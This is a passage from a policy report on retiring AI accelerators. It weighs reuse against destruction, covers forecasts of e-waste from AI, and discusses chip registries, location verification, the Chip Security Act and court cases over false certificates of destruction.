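But an accelerator soon uses more energy than it took to make. An H100 running at its full 700 watts, on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would cause 225 kilograms of emissions in a little over a month. If a newer chip does the same work with much less electricity, keeping the old one in use can increase total emissions. Cao and colleagues measured this by running Llama 70B, a mid-sized language model, on several generations of hardware. The results below assume China's electricity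 mix. A token is a short piece of text, typically part of a word.

| | Eight B200s (new) | Eight H100s (used) | Eight A100 80GBs (used) | 128 V100s (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $600,000 | $148,000 | $46,400 | $7,680 |
| Tokens per second | 37,045 | 19,885 | 8,642 | 1,512 |
| Cost per million tokens over five years | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| Carbon dioxide per million tokens | 25 g | 33 g | 60 g | 1,015 g |

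The used A100s are the cheapest of the four but emit about 2.5 times as much as new B200s for the same output. The V100s emit about 41 times as much. The comparison makes the used chips look cheaper relative to the B200s than they are, because the B200 price covers a full system and the other prices cover only the accelerators. Cao and colleagues conclude that reuse makes environmental sense only where electricity is both cheap and clean.

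Reuse avoids manufacturing emissions only if the buyer would otherwise have ordered a new chip and the manufacturer makes one fewer as a result. While demand exceeds supply, the manufacturer will sell the new chip to someone else. The used chip is then still valuable to its owner and adds to the world's computing capacity, but it doesn't reduce production.

### Forecasts of waste from AI

The best-known forecast of e-waste from AI is by Wang and colleagues, who published *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* in Nature Computational Science in October 2024. They forecast a total for 2023 to 2030 of 1.2 million tonnes if hardware production grows by 41% a year, and 5 million if demand for computing grows by 136% a year. Resource Recycling reported that they counted only the main AI computing hardware, such as GPU servers. They assumed that operators discard servers after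 three years, according to *Garbage Out*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Wang and colleagues also estimated that keeping servers for one more year would avoid 62% of the projected waste and that reusing their modules would avoid 42%, according to the summary in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a paper on sorting data center hardware by computer vision. The 62% looks surprisingly high for a single year. Fast growth explains much of it, because operators bought the servers retired in any year one service life earlier, when they were buying far fewer. The next table shows how the amount retired in 2030 changes with service life under steady growth, with the three-year result set to 100.

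| Service life | Year of purchase | Retired in 2030, purchases growing 41% a year | Retired in 2030, purchases growing 115% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 years | 2026 | 71 | 47 |
| 5 years | 2025 | 50 | 22 |
| 6 years | 2024 | 36 | 10 |

The 115% column uses the growth in computing demand from one of the 2024 study's middle scenarios. With a six-year life, which cloud companies commonly use in their accounts, the 2030 total falls to between a tenth and about a third of the three-year result. Most of the difference is waste delayed past 2030, when the forecast stops. Servers bought in 2027, for example, become waste in 2033 instead of 2030. At 136% growth, retiring every server one year later would cut the total up to 2030 by 58%, even if companies bought just as many servers. Much of the 62% is therefore probably delayed waste, though the delay still gives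 recyclers time to build capacity.

A newer study by Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, assumes a life of four to six years and estimates that waste from AI servers will reach 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes a year by 2030. De Vries-Gao worked from how many AI chips the manufacturer TSMC can package, whereas Wang and colleagues started from expected demand for computing. Daoud (2026), in *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%*, adds that the earlier estimates treated every server running any AI work as dedicated AI hardware. The headline comparison needs care because the 5 million tonnes is a total for eight years and the new figure is for one. Even so, starting from what factories can produce seems the sounder method. If all the waste in the new estimate consisted of 130-kilogram servers with eight accelerators each, operators would be retiring 8 to 14 million accelerators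 a year.

Despite the lower figure, De Vries-Gao calls for longer use, better recycling and more openness from the companies behind data centers, according to VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026).

In September 2026, the Basel Action Network announced a far higher forecast of 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes a year by 2030 in *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026). The group counts power, cooling, storage and network equipment as well as servers, and adds phones, computers and telecoms equipment that it expects AI to make obsolete early. It estimates that servers, accelerators and racks make up only 13% of the equipment in a data center by mass. Its model uses about 70,000 tonnes of equipment per gigawatt, and the group cites a forecast of up to 219 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to 3DM's *BAN报告：人工智能相关设备到2050年或产生逾6亿吨电子垃圾* (2026). Multiplying the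 two gives about 15 million tonnes in all the world's data centers. Even the low forecast of 8.6 million tonnes a year is over half of that, so either the assumed replacement cycles are very short or much of the waste comes from outside data centers.

A UN University report from June 2026 falls between these estimates. According to The News International's *AI could generate e-waste equal to 250 Eiffel Towers a year* (2026), the report compares AI's yearly electronic waste in 2030 to 250 Eiffel Towers. That is about 2.5 million tonnes, using the tower's full weight.

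De Vries-Gao's estimate is the most useful for a decision about accelerators because it covers only the machines that contain them. It is less than 0.3% of the 82 million tonnes of electronic waste that *E-Waste-Bench* cites as the projection for 2030. Reusing accelerators would therefore do little to reduce the world's electronic waste, and the case for it depends more on money.

### Reuse schemes and their checks on buyers

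Several companies set up ways to resell or reuse accelerators in 2026. The US firm Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July. It matches buyers' requests with "qualified suppliers" and helps with logistics and the transaction, but SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) mentions no similar qualification for buyers. Requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to the article.

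In Norway, the data center developer Fossefall and the recycling group NG Nordic announced a joint scheme for used GPUs in September. NG Nordic will collect the GPUs, wipe any data, and test, prepare and resell the chips, according to *Fossefall og NG Nordic går sammen om brukte GPU-er* (Mehammer, 2026). These steps don't include checking who the buyers are. Fossefall plans to spend at least $30 billion on GPUs in the coming years, so most of the chips the scheme is meant for are not yet in service.

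On October 20, the Japanese company Extreme-D launched an infrastructure service for private AI systems that runs on retired GPU servers obtained through IT disposal contractors. Its partners are TES-AMM Japan, one such contractor, and Cornelis Networks, which makes network equipment. The launch summary in クラウド Watch's *エクストリーム-D、IT資産処分を通じて確保したGPUサーバーを使ったAIインフラ事業を開始* (2026) mentions no checks on customers.

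All three companies may well screen their customers. Export law applies to them whether or not they advertise their screening, and trade journalists rarely ask about compliance. An operator that sells through such a scheme should still ask who screens buyers and whether the screening covers the buyers' own customers.

### Whether resale makes chips harder to trace

The main objection to reuse is that a sold chip still works. The eBay cluster has the computing power of about 3,000 H100s, and the buyer could split it among hundreds of companies. Every sale adds a holder to the custody record, and any holder might lose the paperwork, go out of business or sell to a customer who lies about the destination. If 95% of the records survive each sale, an investigator could trace about 81 of every 100 chips after four sales.

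Supporters of reuse can reply that a documented sale is easier to trace than an unverified destruction. A good sales record gives the chip's serial number and the buyer's name and address. An investigator can visit and ask to see the chip, or verify an H100's identity by attestation, and a buyer who can't produce the chip has to explain why. A certificate that lists only the weight of shredded equipment can't be used to trace a particular chip. If the certificate is false, the owner won't be looking for the chip either, because they believe it was destroyed.

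Prices strengthen this reply. An H100 sells for $18,500 but contains perhaps $30 of metal, so a worker ordered to shred one would be strongly tempted to keep it and sign the form anyway. A rule that required owners to shred valuable chips would put more people in that position. It would also be expensive. Shredding the accelerators in the eBay cluster would destroy about $18 million of equipment at the price Cao and colleagues found.

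The reply is flawed because it compares a good sales record with a bad destruction record. If a witness checks each chip's serial number and watches the chip go into the shredder, no one can divert it later. Even a good sales record covers only the buyers so far, and a later buyer could still divert the chip.

The choice between reuse and destruction matters most for the A100 and newer chips. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,000 under the US export rules, well below the main threshold of 4,800. The 16GB version sells for $60, so neither its owner nor the government loses much whether it is reused or destroyed. Owners most want to sell chips like the A100 and H100, which are worth thousands of dollars, but the government most wants to keep track of these chips because they are above the threshold.

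Owners can get more use out of aging accelerators without transferring them to anyone else, by moving them to lighter work or renting out their computing time. CoreWeave has signed contracts for its A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, and it can fulfil them while the chips stay in its own data centers. An owner who sells could require the buyer to report any later sale, but could do little to enforce this against a third or fourth owner who never signed the contract.

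## The case for a chip record that ends in verified destruction

A seller can't follow a chip past its first few buyers, but a government could require every new owner to register it. Since 2023, AI governance researchers have proposed official registries that would keep a custody record for each AI accelerator. Some want a registry to enforce US export controls. Others want one for a future AI treaty, under which governments would need to know how much computing power each side has.

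A registry also needs a rule for closing a record, because every chip eventually fails or goes to a shredder. The proposals cover sales in far more detail than destruction. The strictest rule is in a draft treaty that no government has adopted.

### What the proposals require for a destroyed chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of such a record, meant for checking compliance with rules on training large AI systems. A "chip owner directory" would link each chip's unique ID to its owner, who would have to report reselling or damaging the chip. Inspectors would test the directory with random checks. Shavit specifies no proof of destruction, but suggests in a footnote that an investigation could follow in the "rare scenario" where an owner has many chips lost or "destroyed beyond recognition." Shredding normally leaves a chip in that state,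 so the scenario would no longer be rare once operators began shredding retired chips by the thousand.

Later that year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry for export controls in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, would run it. Owners would have to report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip. Every two weeks, BIS would call in a random selection of registered chips for inspection. An owner who failed to produce one could face an investigation or a temporary ban on buying more. Fist and Grunewald don't specify what an owner must submit to show that a chip was destroyed.

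*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a database of chips' serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give the last owner of a scrapped chip a reason to keep proof of its destruction. Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) recommended that owners notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. These notices would cover a sale to a disposition contractor but not the shredding that follows.

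Studies of how rival governments could check on each other start from the total stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Retired chips have to leave eventually, so the system needs an agreed way to release them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want governments to be able to confirm that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. A warehouse of accelerators that the owner has reported as scrap would be a hidden stock of this kind. Their methods include interviews and whistleblower programs, whose effectiveness they expect to depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Faking the destruction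 of a few thousand chips might take only a handful of people at one plant.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the most complete rule. Its main purpose is to ban the training of the most powerful AI systems, and it acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. Countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about 50 A100s by their export control scores) and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, and an international technical body would have to approve the move.

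The treaty would treat a broken, surplus or retired chip as a working one until the technical body had arranged to certify its destruction. Nobody could destroy a chip without oversight, and the method would need the body's approval. The country would then file a destruction certificate. Selling parts from a dead chip would require special permission. The draft leaves the details, including the criteria for approval, to an unwritten annex.

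The 2026 papers return to lighter rules. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, again with random requests to send in a chip, this time within 24 to 48 hours. Their steps don't cover an owner who says the requested chip has been destroyed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) supports mandatory reporting of "possession, transfer, and decommissioning," an idea it credits to Fist and Grunewald, but its discussion of registries doesn't explain how to check a decommissioning report.

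| Proposal | Who reports a destroyed chip | Proof required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The owner | None specified | Inspectors, by random checks; investigation possible after large losses |
| Fist and Grunewald | The owner | None specified | BIS, by random checks of registered chips |
| Draft treaty | The country that holds it | Certificate of supervised destruction | International technical body |
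| Avellar and Grunewald | No step for this | None specified | BIS or accredited auditors, by random checks of registered chips |

### Dead entries and false removals

If a registry never removed dead chips, a smuggler could explain a missing chip by saying it had broken, and many honest owners would be giving the same explanation. How many depends on how often accelerators need replacing, and estimates vary widely. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, while Fist and Grunewald calculate around 5% for A100s in heavy use. At 5%, about 23% of the chips bought in one year would be dead five years later, assuming nobody repaired them. If BIS then asked for 500 of those chips at random, about 113 of the owners would have nothing to send. At 0.45%, there would be about 11.

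Planned retirement would make this much worse, because operators scrap whole clusters at a time. Eventually most entries for an old chip model would refer to chips that no longer exist, and an inspector could learn almost nothing from a missing chip.

The obvious fix is to remove a chip when its owner reports it destroyed, but that gives a dishonest owner a way out. Suppose an operator retires 8,000 H100s, has 7,000 of them shredded, and quietly sells the other 1,000 for $18,500 each. It makes $18.5 million from the secret sale. The registry's rule for removal then determines what an investigator would see:

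- With no removals, the registry still lists all 8,000, and the investigator can't tell the 1,000 sold chips from the 7,000 scrapped ones.
- With removal on request, the operator reports 8,000 destroyed and all of them leave the list. Nobody has a reason to look for any of them.
- With verified removal, a witness confirms 7,000 serial numbers. The other 1,000 stay on the list under the operator's name, and the operator has to explain where they are.

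Random inspections don't solve the second problem, because inspectors choose only from chips that are still registered. Fist and Grunewald designed their program to have a 90% chance of detecting within six months that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of 1 million. If the owners had already reported those 10,000 as destroyed, BIS would never ask to inspect them, and the chance of detection would be zero.

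An unusually high number of reports could still expose the owners. In a registry of 10 million chips with 0.45% failing each year, BIS would expect 45,000 reports of dead chips, so an extra 10,000 false reports would stand out. With 5% failing, it would expect 500,000 reports, and the same 10,000 would add only 2%. Large planned retirements would make the false reports even harder to detect.

A false report carries some risk for the owner. If BIS closed the record instead of deleting it, and someone later found the chip in Shenzhen, investigators could use the serial number to identify the company that had reported it destroyed. They would have weaker evidence without a registry. But someone has to find the chip first, and US officials can't inspect Chinese data centers at will. The owner could also blame the contractor, which might have issued a false certificate without the owner's knowledge.

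The draft treaty avoids both problems by leaving the burden on the owner until someone has verified the destruction. That would inconvenience many honest companies. Each warranty return of a failed module, for example, would need two weeks' notice and an approval. Operators would also have to store dead chips securely until an inspector came. A chip lost in a fire might stay on record forever unless the annex made an exception.

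Owners can keep or resell working chips under a rule that requires verified destruction. The treaty allows sales between member countries, with a presumption of approval, and a used A100 could have six owners before its record closed. The rule conflicts more with the trade in parts. A refurbisher would need permission to reuse components from a dead module, because a chip package moved to another board could keep working under a new serial number.

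### Tracking only the chips that work

A simpler policy would ignore dead chips and track working ones. A shredded chip can't train an AI system, so an export control agency cares whether a usable chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. If the agency could check the location of every chip in use, it might not need to know what happened to the rest.

The leading method is ping-based location verification. A landmark server at a position known to the agency sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. The method gives only a maximum distance, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location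 verification is the new export control battleground*, so it can show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country without revealing its exact position.

The method looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They base these figures on estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Avellar and Grunewald also report that developers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own.

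*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged methods by whether the result can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily an agency can repeat the check. They rated pings best overall, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and the mail-in inspections that Fist and Grunewald favored, and would use physical inspections to follow up on leads. They expected deployment to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. They also warned of significant shortcomings that they think policymakers have largely overlooked.

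CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule that lets companies try different methods, after which BIS could mandate the best ones. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. That body would be keeping something close to a chip registry, and would need to know which retired chips had been destroyed. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a chip absent from its intended location had been moved or destroyed.

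### When a chip stops answering

Pings work only for chips that have power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this leaves a gap between export and installation, when a chip is in a crate or a warehouse. A second gap begins when an operator unplugs the chip for the last time, and it does not end on its own.

| What happened to the chip | Response to a ping | What could settle it |
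|---|---|---|
| The owner unplugged it and put it in storage | None | Plugging it in again |
| It is running in a data center with no outside connection | None | An inspection of the site |
| It broke | None | An inspection of the module, though it can't sign a reply |
| A contractor shredded it | None | A reliable record made at the time |
| Someone diverted it and keeps it offline | None | Finding it |

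Someone who buys a diverted chip has no reason to let it respond to location checks. A delayed or suspicious response might expose a careless smuggler, but a careful one would block the connection. Location verification therefore depends on questioning the last declared owner when a chip stops responding. If that owner can claim without proof that the chip broke and was scrapped, location verification has the same loophole as a registry that removes chips on request.

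*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* offers a partial answer, which is that authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding at once. This is reasonable for a cluster in the middle of its working life, but at retirement many chips stop responding at once for ordinary reasons. The 9,600 A100s that Core 4 Solutions listed on eBay would all have done so when they were disconnected, regardless of who bought them afterwards. An alert would therefore be useful only if the agency already knew about planned retirements and could check what happened to the chips next.

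Pings are also poorly suited to the oldest controlled chips. The A100 lacks the key that lets an H100 sign a reply, and Nvidia's location service will reportedly begin with its newer Blackwell chips. The A100s that operators are retiring now would need a different kind of check.

Designers can make a chip that turns itself off unless it regularly receives permission to continue. It would then matter much less if a chip went silent, since a diverted chip would soon become useless. The draft treaty lists remote deactivation as an option. US legislators have so far decided against it, partly because customers would be reluctant to buy a chip that someone else can switch off.

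Supporters of tracking only working chips can still argue that retired chips matter little because new ones will soon supply nearly all of the world's computing power. The draft treaty counters that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It also estimates that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a cluster that no longer interests a leading AI company could train a more capable system each year it stayed in service. This argument is more persuasive for a treaty, where one hidden cluster could be a violation, than for export controls, because smugglers already have larger sources than scrap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China through 2025.

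### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced accelerators and computers containing them, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

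The revised text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country." The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. It can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic site audits would count. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which quotes these passages, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an owner might know when to expect the auditors and move evidence before they arrive.

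The wording covers only some resales. If a US data center sold a used H100 to a buyer in Malaysia, that would be an export, so the chip would need a security mechanism. The requirement would also apply to a later sale within Malaysia or to Thailand, but not to a sale from Virginia to a trader in Texas, because the chip would stay in the United States.

The requirement doesn't mention retirement or destruction. If an exported chip stopped responding after five years, the Commerce Department's regulations would have to specify whether that counts as credible evidence of diversion and what the owner must show. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also have let the department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. That record would need a rule for removing chips, even if Congress didn't write one.

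The BIS registries that researchers have proposed would also mainly record exported chips. Fist and Grunewald designed theirs for exports, and cite a report that most of the roughly 550,000 H100s Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 would go to US companies. Many of the H100s retired in the next few years would therefore have no entry unless Congress extended the registry to domestic owners. Shavit's directory and the draft treaty would both cover a chip that stays in one country.

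The Act's supporters hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which may also include two other chip security bills. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three bills. As of December 4, Congress had not released the defense bill's text. It could come out that week and could differ from the committee's version.

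### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which reported on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

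Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia's public actions also make "infeasible" hard to defend. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that the company already offers customers opt-in location monitoring. "Untested" is fairer, because a service for willing customers is very different from a system that has to catch unwilling ones.

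Nvidia has also objected to anything that could act as a backdoor, kill switch or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it to require a kill switch or "geofencing," which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This exclusion protects honest customers from losing their hardware to a mistake or an attack, but it also means that a chip diverted after a false destruction report would keep working.

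On privacy, the Heritage Foundation argues that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. CAIS Action Fund says data centers with no outside connection could use site audits instead. However, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

A registry would raise a different privacy problem from pings. It would show the government how many chips each company owns, how fast it replaces them and who buys the old ones, all of which competitors would like to know. Exporters already file shipment details electronically, and the government keeps those filings confidential, which sets a precedent for exported chips. Companies have no similar duty for chips they buy and retire at home, and would probably resist such a duty more strongly.

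*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips from manufacturers' records and expects a registry to cost little to manage. Fist and Grunewald estimate that BIS could set one up and pilot inspections for under $1 million, or run a full program for about $11 million a year.

Checking every destruction would cost far more. Fist and Grunewald allow $50 of staff time to inspect one chip. If operators retire 8 to 14 million accelerators a year by 2030, as De Vries-Gao's waste estimate implies, checking each one at that price would cost $400 million to $700 million. The Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal 2027. The cost to BIS would be lower than that range because the retirements are worldwide, many of the chips would be resold, and an inspector could watch a batch being shredded faster than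 examine each chip separately. BIS still couldn't do the work with its own staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors for export checks, a system that doesn't yet exist. The same auditors could witness destruction, probably at the plants that R2v3 and NAID AAA auditors already visit.

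## What a certificate of destruction has proved in practice

A certificate of destruction normally carries only the contractor's signature, and the client often has no other evidence of what happened to the equipment. An accredited auditor at the shredder would add a second signature. A few disputes over retired equipment have reached courts and regulators, and the records of those cases are detailed enough to compare the paperwork with where the equipment went.

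Villanova (2026) argues in *Building a defensible E-scrap evidence file* that clients expect a single certificate to prove more than it can. A pickup record is evidence that equipment left the building, and a receiving record is evidence that it arrived, but neither shows what happened next. A contractor's R2 or e-Stewards certification describes how the firm generally works, not what it did with one customer's load. Villanova's companies work in this kind of documentation and would gain from more demand for it, but the cases below support these distinctions.

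Greentec's *Certificate of Recycling* (2026), issued to the University of Waterloo in Canada, is an ordinary example. It gives a total weight of 6,399 pounds and states that Greentec erased any data and removed and destroyed all company ID tags. The university presumably doesn't want its tags found on someone else's computer, but the tags might also have helped someone trace a particular machine.

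### Morgan Stanley and the moving company

In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth management business cleared out its two main data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The job covered about 4,900 devices, including some 1,000 hard drives in storage arrays, plus about 8,000 backup tapes. Many of the devices held no data, but some held unencrypted customer records. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) gives the findings of a later investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The bank settled without admitting or denying them.

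Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The mover had bid for the work jointly with a disposition contractor, which the SEC calls IT Corp A. Under the contract, IT Corp A would wipe the devices and resell them, and Morgan Stanley would get 60% to 70% of the proceeds. The bank would also receive an inventory, a report on what became of the devices, and certificates for any that IT Corp A destroyed.

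For a short time, IT Corp A logged the devices in a database as it collected, wiped and sold them, and issued certificates for those it destroyed. Morgan Stanley had direct access to the database, but the SEC found that nobody at the bank monitored it.

Early in the project, the mover stopped using IT Corp A and began selling the devices, unwiped, to a different company. The bank had never vetted this buyer and didn't know about the change. In *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps*, Paben (2022) uses court documents to identify the mover as Triple Crown, of New York, and the buyer as AnythingIT, of New Jersey. Triple Crown presented the sale as an auction, but AnythingIT was the only bidder. AnythingIT had the equipment to wipe the drives, but nobody asked it to, and it understood that they had already been wiped.

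AnythingIT gave Triple Crown certificates of indemnification, which stated only that AnythingIT had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. Triple Crown emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Anyone at the bank who read them would have seen the logo and letterhead of AnythingIT, an unfamiliar company, and no mention of wiping, but according to the SEC, the bank didn't review them. It also paid Triple Crown's invoices for wiping that nobody had done.

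On October 25, 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say he had bought drives on an auction site and could read the bank's data on them. He suggested that the bank get "some kind of verification of data destruction" from the firms it sold equipment to. Morgan Stanley bought those drives back. In June 2021 it obtained 14 more from another buyer, and 13 of them held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives from the project were still missing when the SEC issued its order.

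There is even less evidence that the 8,000 tapes were destroyed. Morgan Stanley learned during its own investigation that they had also gone to AnythingIT, and in January 2018 it emailed the company to ask what had happened to them. AnythingIT replied that it had sent them for incineration in June 2016, but that the lot number in the bank's email didn't match its own. The bank has no other evidence of their destruction.

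The companies disagree about who was at fault. Morgan Stanley told a court that AnythingIT had failed to wipe the devices. AnythingIT told Resource Recycling that it had only bought liquidated equipment and that nobody had hired it to destroy data. The SEC's account supports AnythingIT on this point.

The SEC penalty was $35 million. With an earlier $60 million fine from the Treasury Department and a $68.2 million settlement with customers, the total came to more than $163 million by Paben's count. *Attorney General Moody Recovers $6.5 Million from Morgan Stanley* (Florida Attorney General's Office) reports that a group of states later obtained another $6.5 million. *Morgan Stanley ‘ignored industry standards’ in data breach* (Staub, 2021) reports that the customers' lawyers alleged the bank had dropped IBM, its previous contractor, to save about $100,000. If that figure is right, the failure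 cost the bank more than 1,600 times what it had hoped to save. Morgan Stanley disputed the allegations.

### Destroyed drives with unfamiliar serial numbers

Morgan Stanley used the same mover in early 2017 to retire 61 servers at Weehawken, New Jersey. This time the equipment was destroyed, but the bank had trouble confirming it.

The first certificate covered the 61 servers, but the bank's rules required one that identified each of the 244 hard drives inside them, so the bank asked for a new version. The serial numbers on the new certificate didn't match the bank's records. The bank suspected that someone had broken the chain of custody and began an internal review. The numbers differed because each drive carried more than one serial number, and the bank and the mover had written down different ones. Nobody could check the labels again because the drives no longer existed. The bank eventually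 used information from the server and drive manufacturers to confirm that the numbers on the certificate belonged to its drives.

The same mistake would be easy to make with accelerators. An operator that collects identifiers over its management network might save each module's electronic ID, while the contractor scans the printed serial number. Both lists could be correct for all 8,000 modules in a shipment and have no entries in common. Nvidia could presumably match them, as the drive makers did, if it kept the right records and was willing to help. It would be simpler for the operator to save both numbers for each module before switching the servers off.

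An official registry would have to treat such a mismatch as a possible theft until someone resolved it. A thief could try to pass off a real theft as a clerical error.

### Apple's case against GEEP Canada

In November 2014 Apple hired GEEP Canada, a recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy used devices within 45 days of receiving them and supply certificates. *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm* (Schwartz, 2020) reports that Apple sent GEEP 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 watches over the next three years. Apple recorded the devices' serial numbers before shipping them.

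Security was tight by the industry's standards. Workers took the devices apart in a locked room with cameras and a metal detector, and Apple's representatives regularly came to watch deliveries (Carr, 2024, *Apple iPhone Recycling Program Has Secrets*). In a surprise audit in August 2017, Apple's auditors found discrepancies in GEEP's paperwork and two bins of intact watches in a part of the plant that the cameras didn't cover.

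Apple then compared its serial numbers with activations on phone networks. It said users in China had activated about 18% of the devices it had sent for destruction. It counted at least 99,975 devices, but the true number could be higher because the check could not detect iPads without a cellular connection or phones that nobody had switched on.

Apple sued GEEP in January 2020 for about C$31 million. According to *The details on Apple's lawsuit against recycling processor* (Paben, 2020), Apple alleged that employees had moved devices out of view of the cameras, altered records to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out labeled as "copper bearings." It also alleged that GEEP had issued certificates of destruction for devices that were going to new owners.

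GEEP acknowledged the thefts but denied liability. It blamed three "rogue" managers, who it said had created or altered destruction records without the executives' knowledge. It sued them and the scrap broker that had allegedly bought the devices. GEEP said in a court claim that one of the managers had admitted diverting iPhones. Another denied any involvement, and the broker's lawyer told Carr that his client had thought he was buying scrap metal.

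No court ruled on any of this. Apple had its case dismissed "without costs" in late January 2025, a day before the five-year limit for bringing it to trial, according to iDrop News' *Apple Drops Lawsuit Against Recycler That Resold iPhones Instead of Destroying Them*. Apple gave no reason. Both companies accepted that someone had resold devices GEEP was supposed to destroy. There are only allegations about exactly how many were resold, what role senior management played and who was responsible for the false certificates.

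The case also allows a comparison between records kept by weight and records kept by serial number. Apple said GEEP had confirmed that at least 11,766 pounds of devices, or about 5.3 tonnes, left the plant intact. An iPhone of that period weighed roughly 130 grams, so the missing weight corresponds to about 41,000 phones, well under half the number Apple found from serial numbers. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums and some of the devices were watches. But anyone relying on weight alone would have had a poor estimate of how many devices were missing.

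One person familiar with the process told Carr that nobody would notice "if you're skimming 100 pounds here and there" from hundreds of thousands of pounds. A hundred pounds of accelerators is about 22 modules with their heat sinks. At the used price of $18,500 each, 22 H100s would be worth about $400,000.

Apple could probably have discovered the thefts sooner, since it had the serial numbers all along. If about one in six devices was back in use, checking 20 at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one.

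### Why a stolen accelerator might go unnoticed

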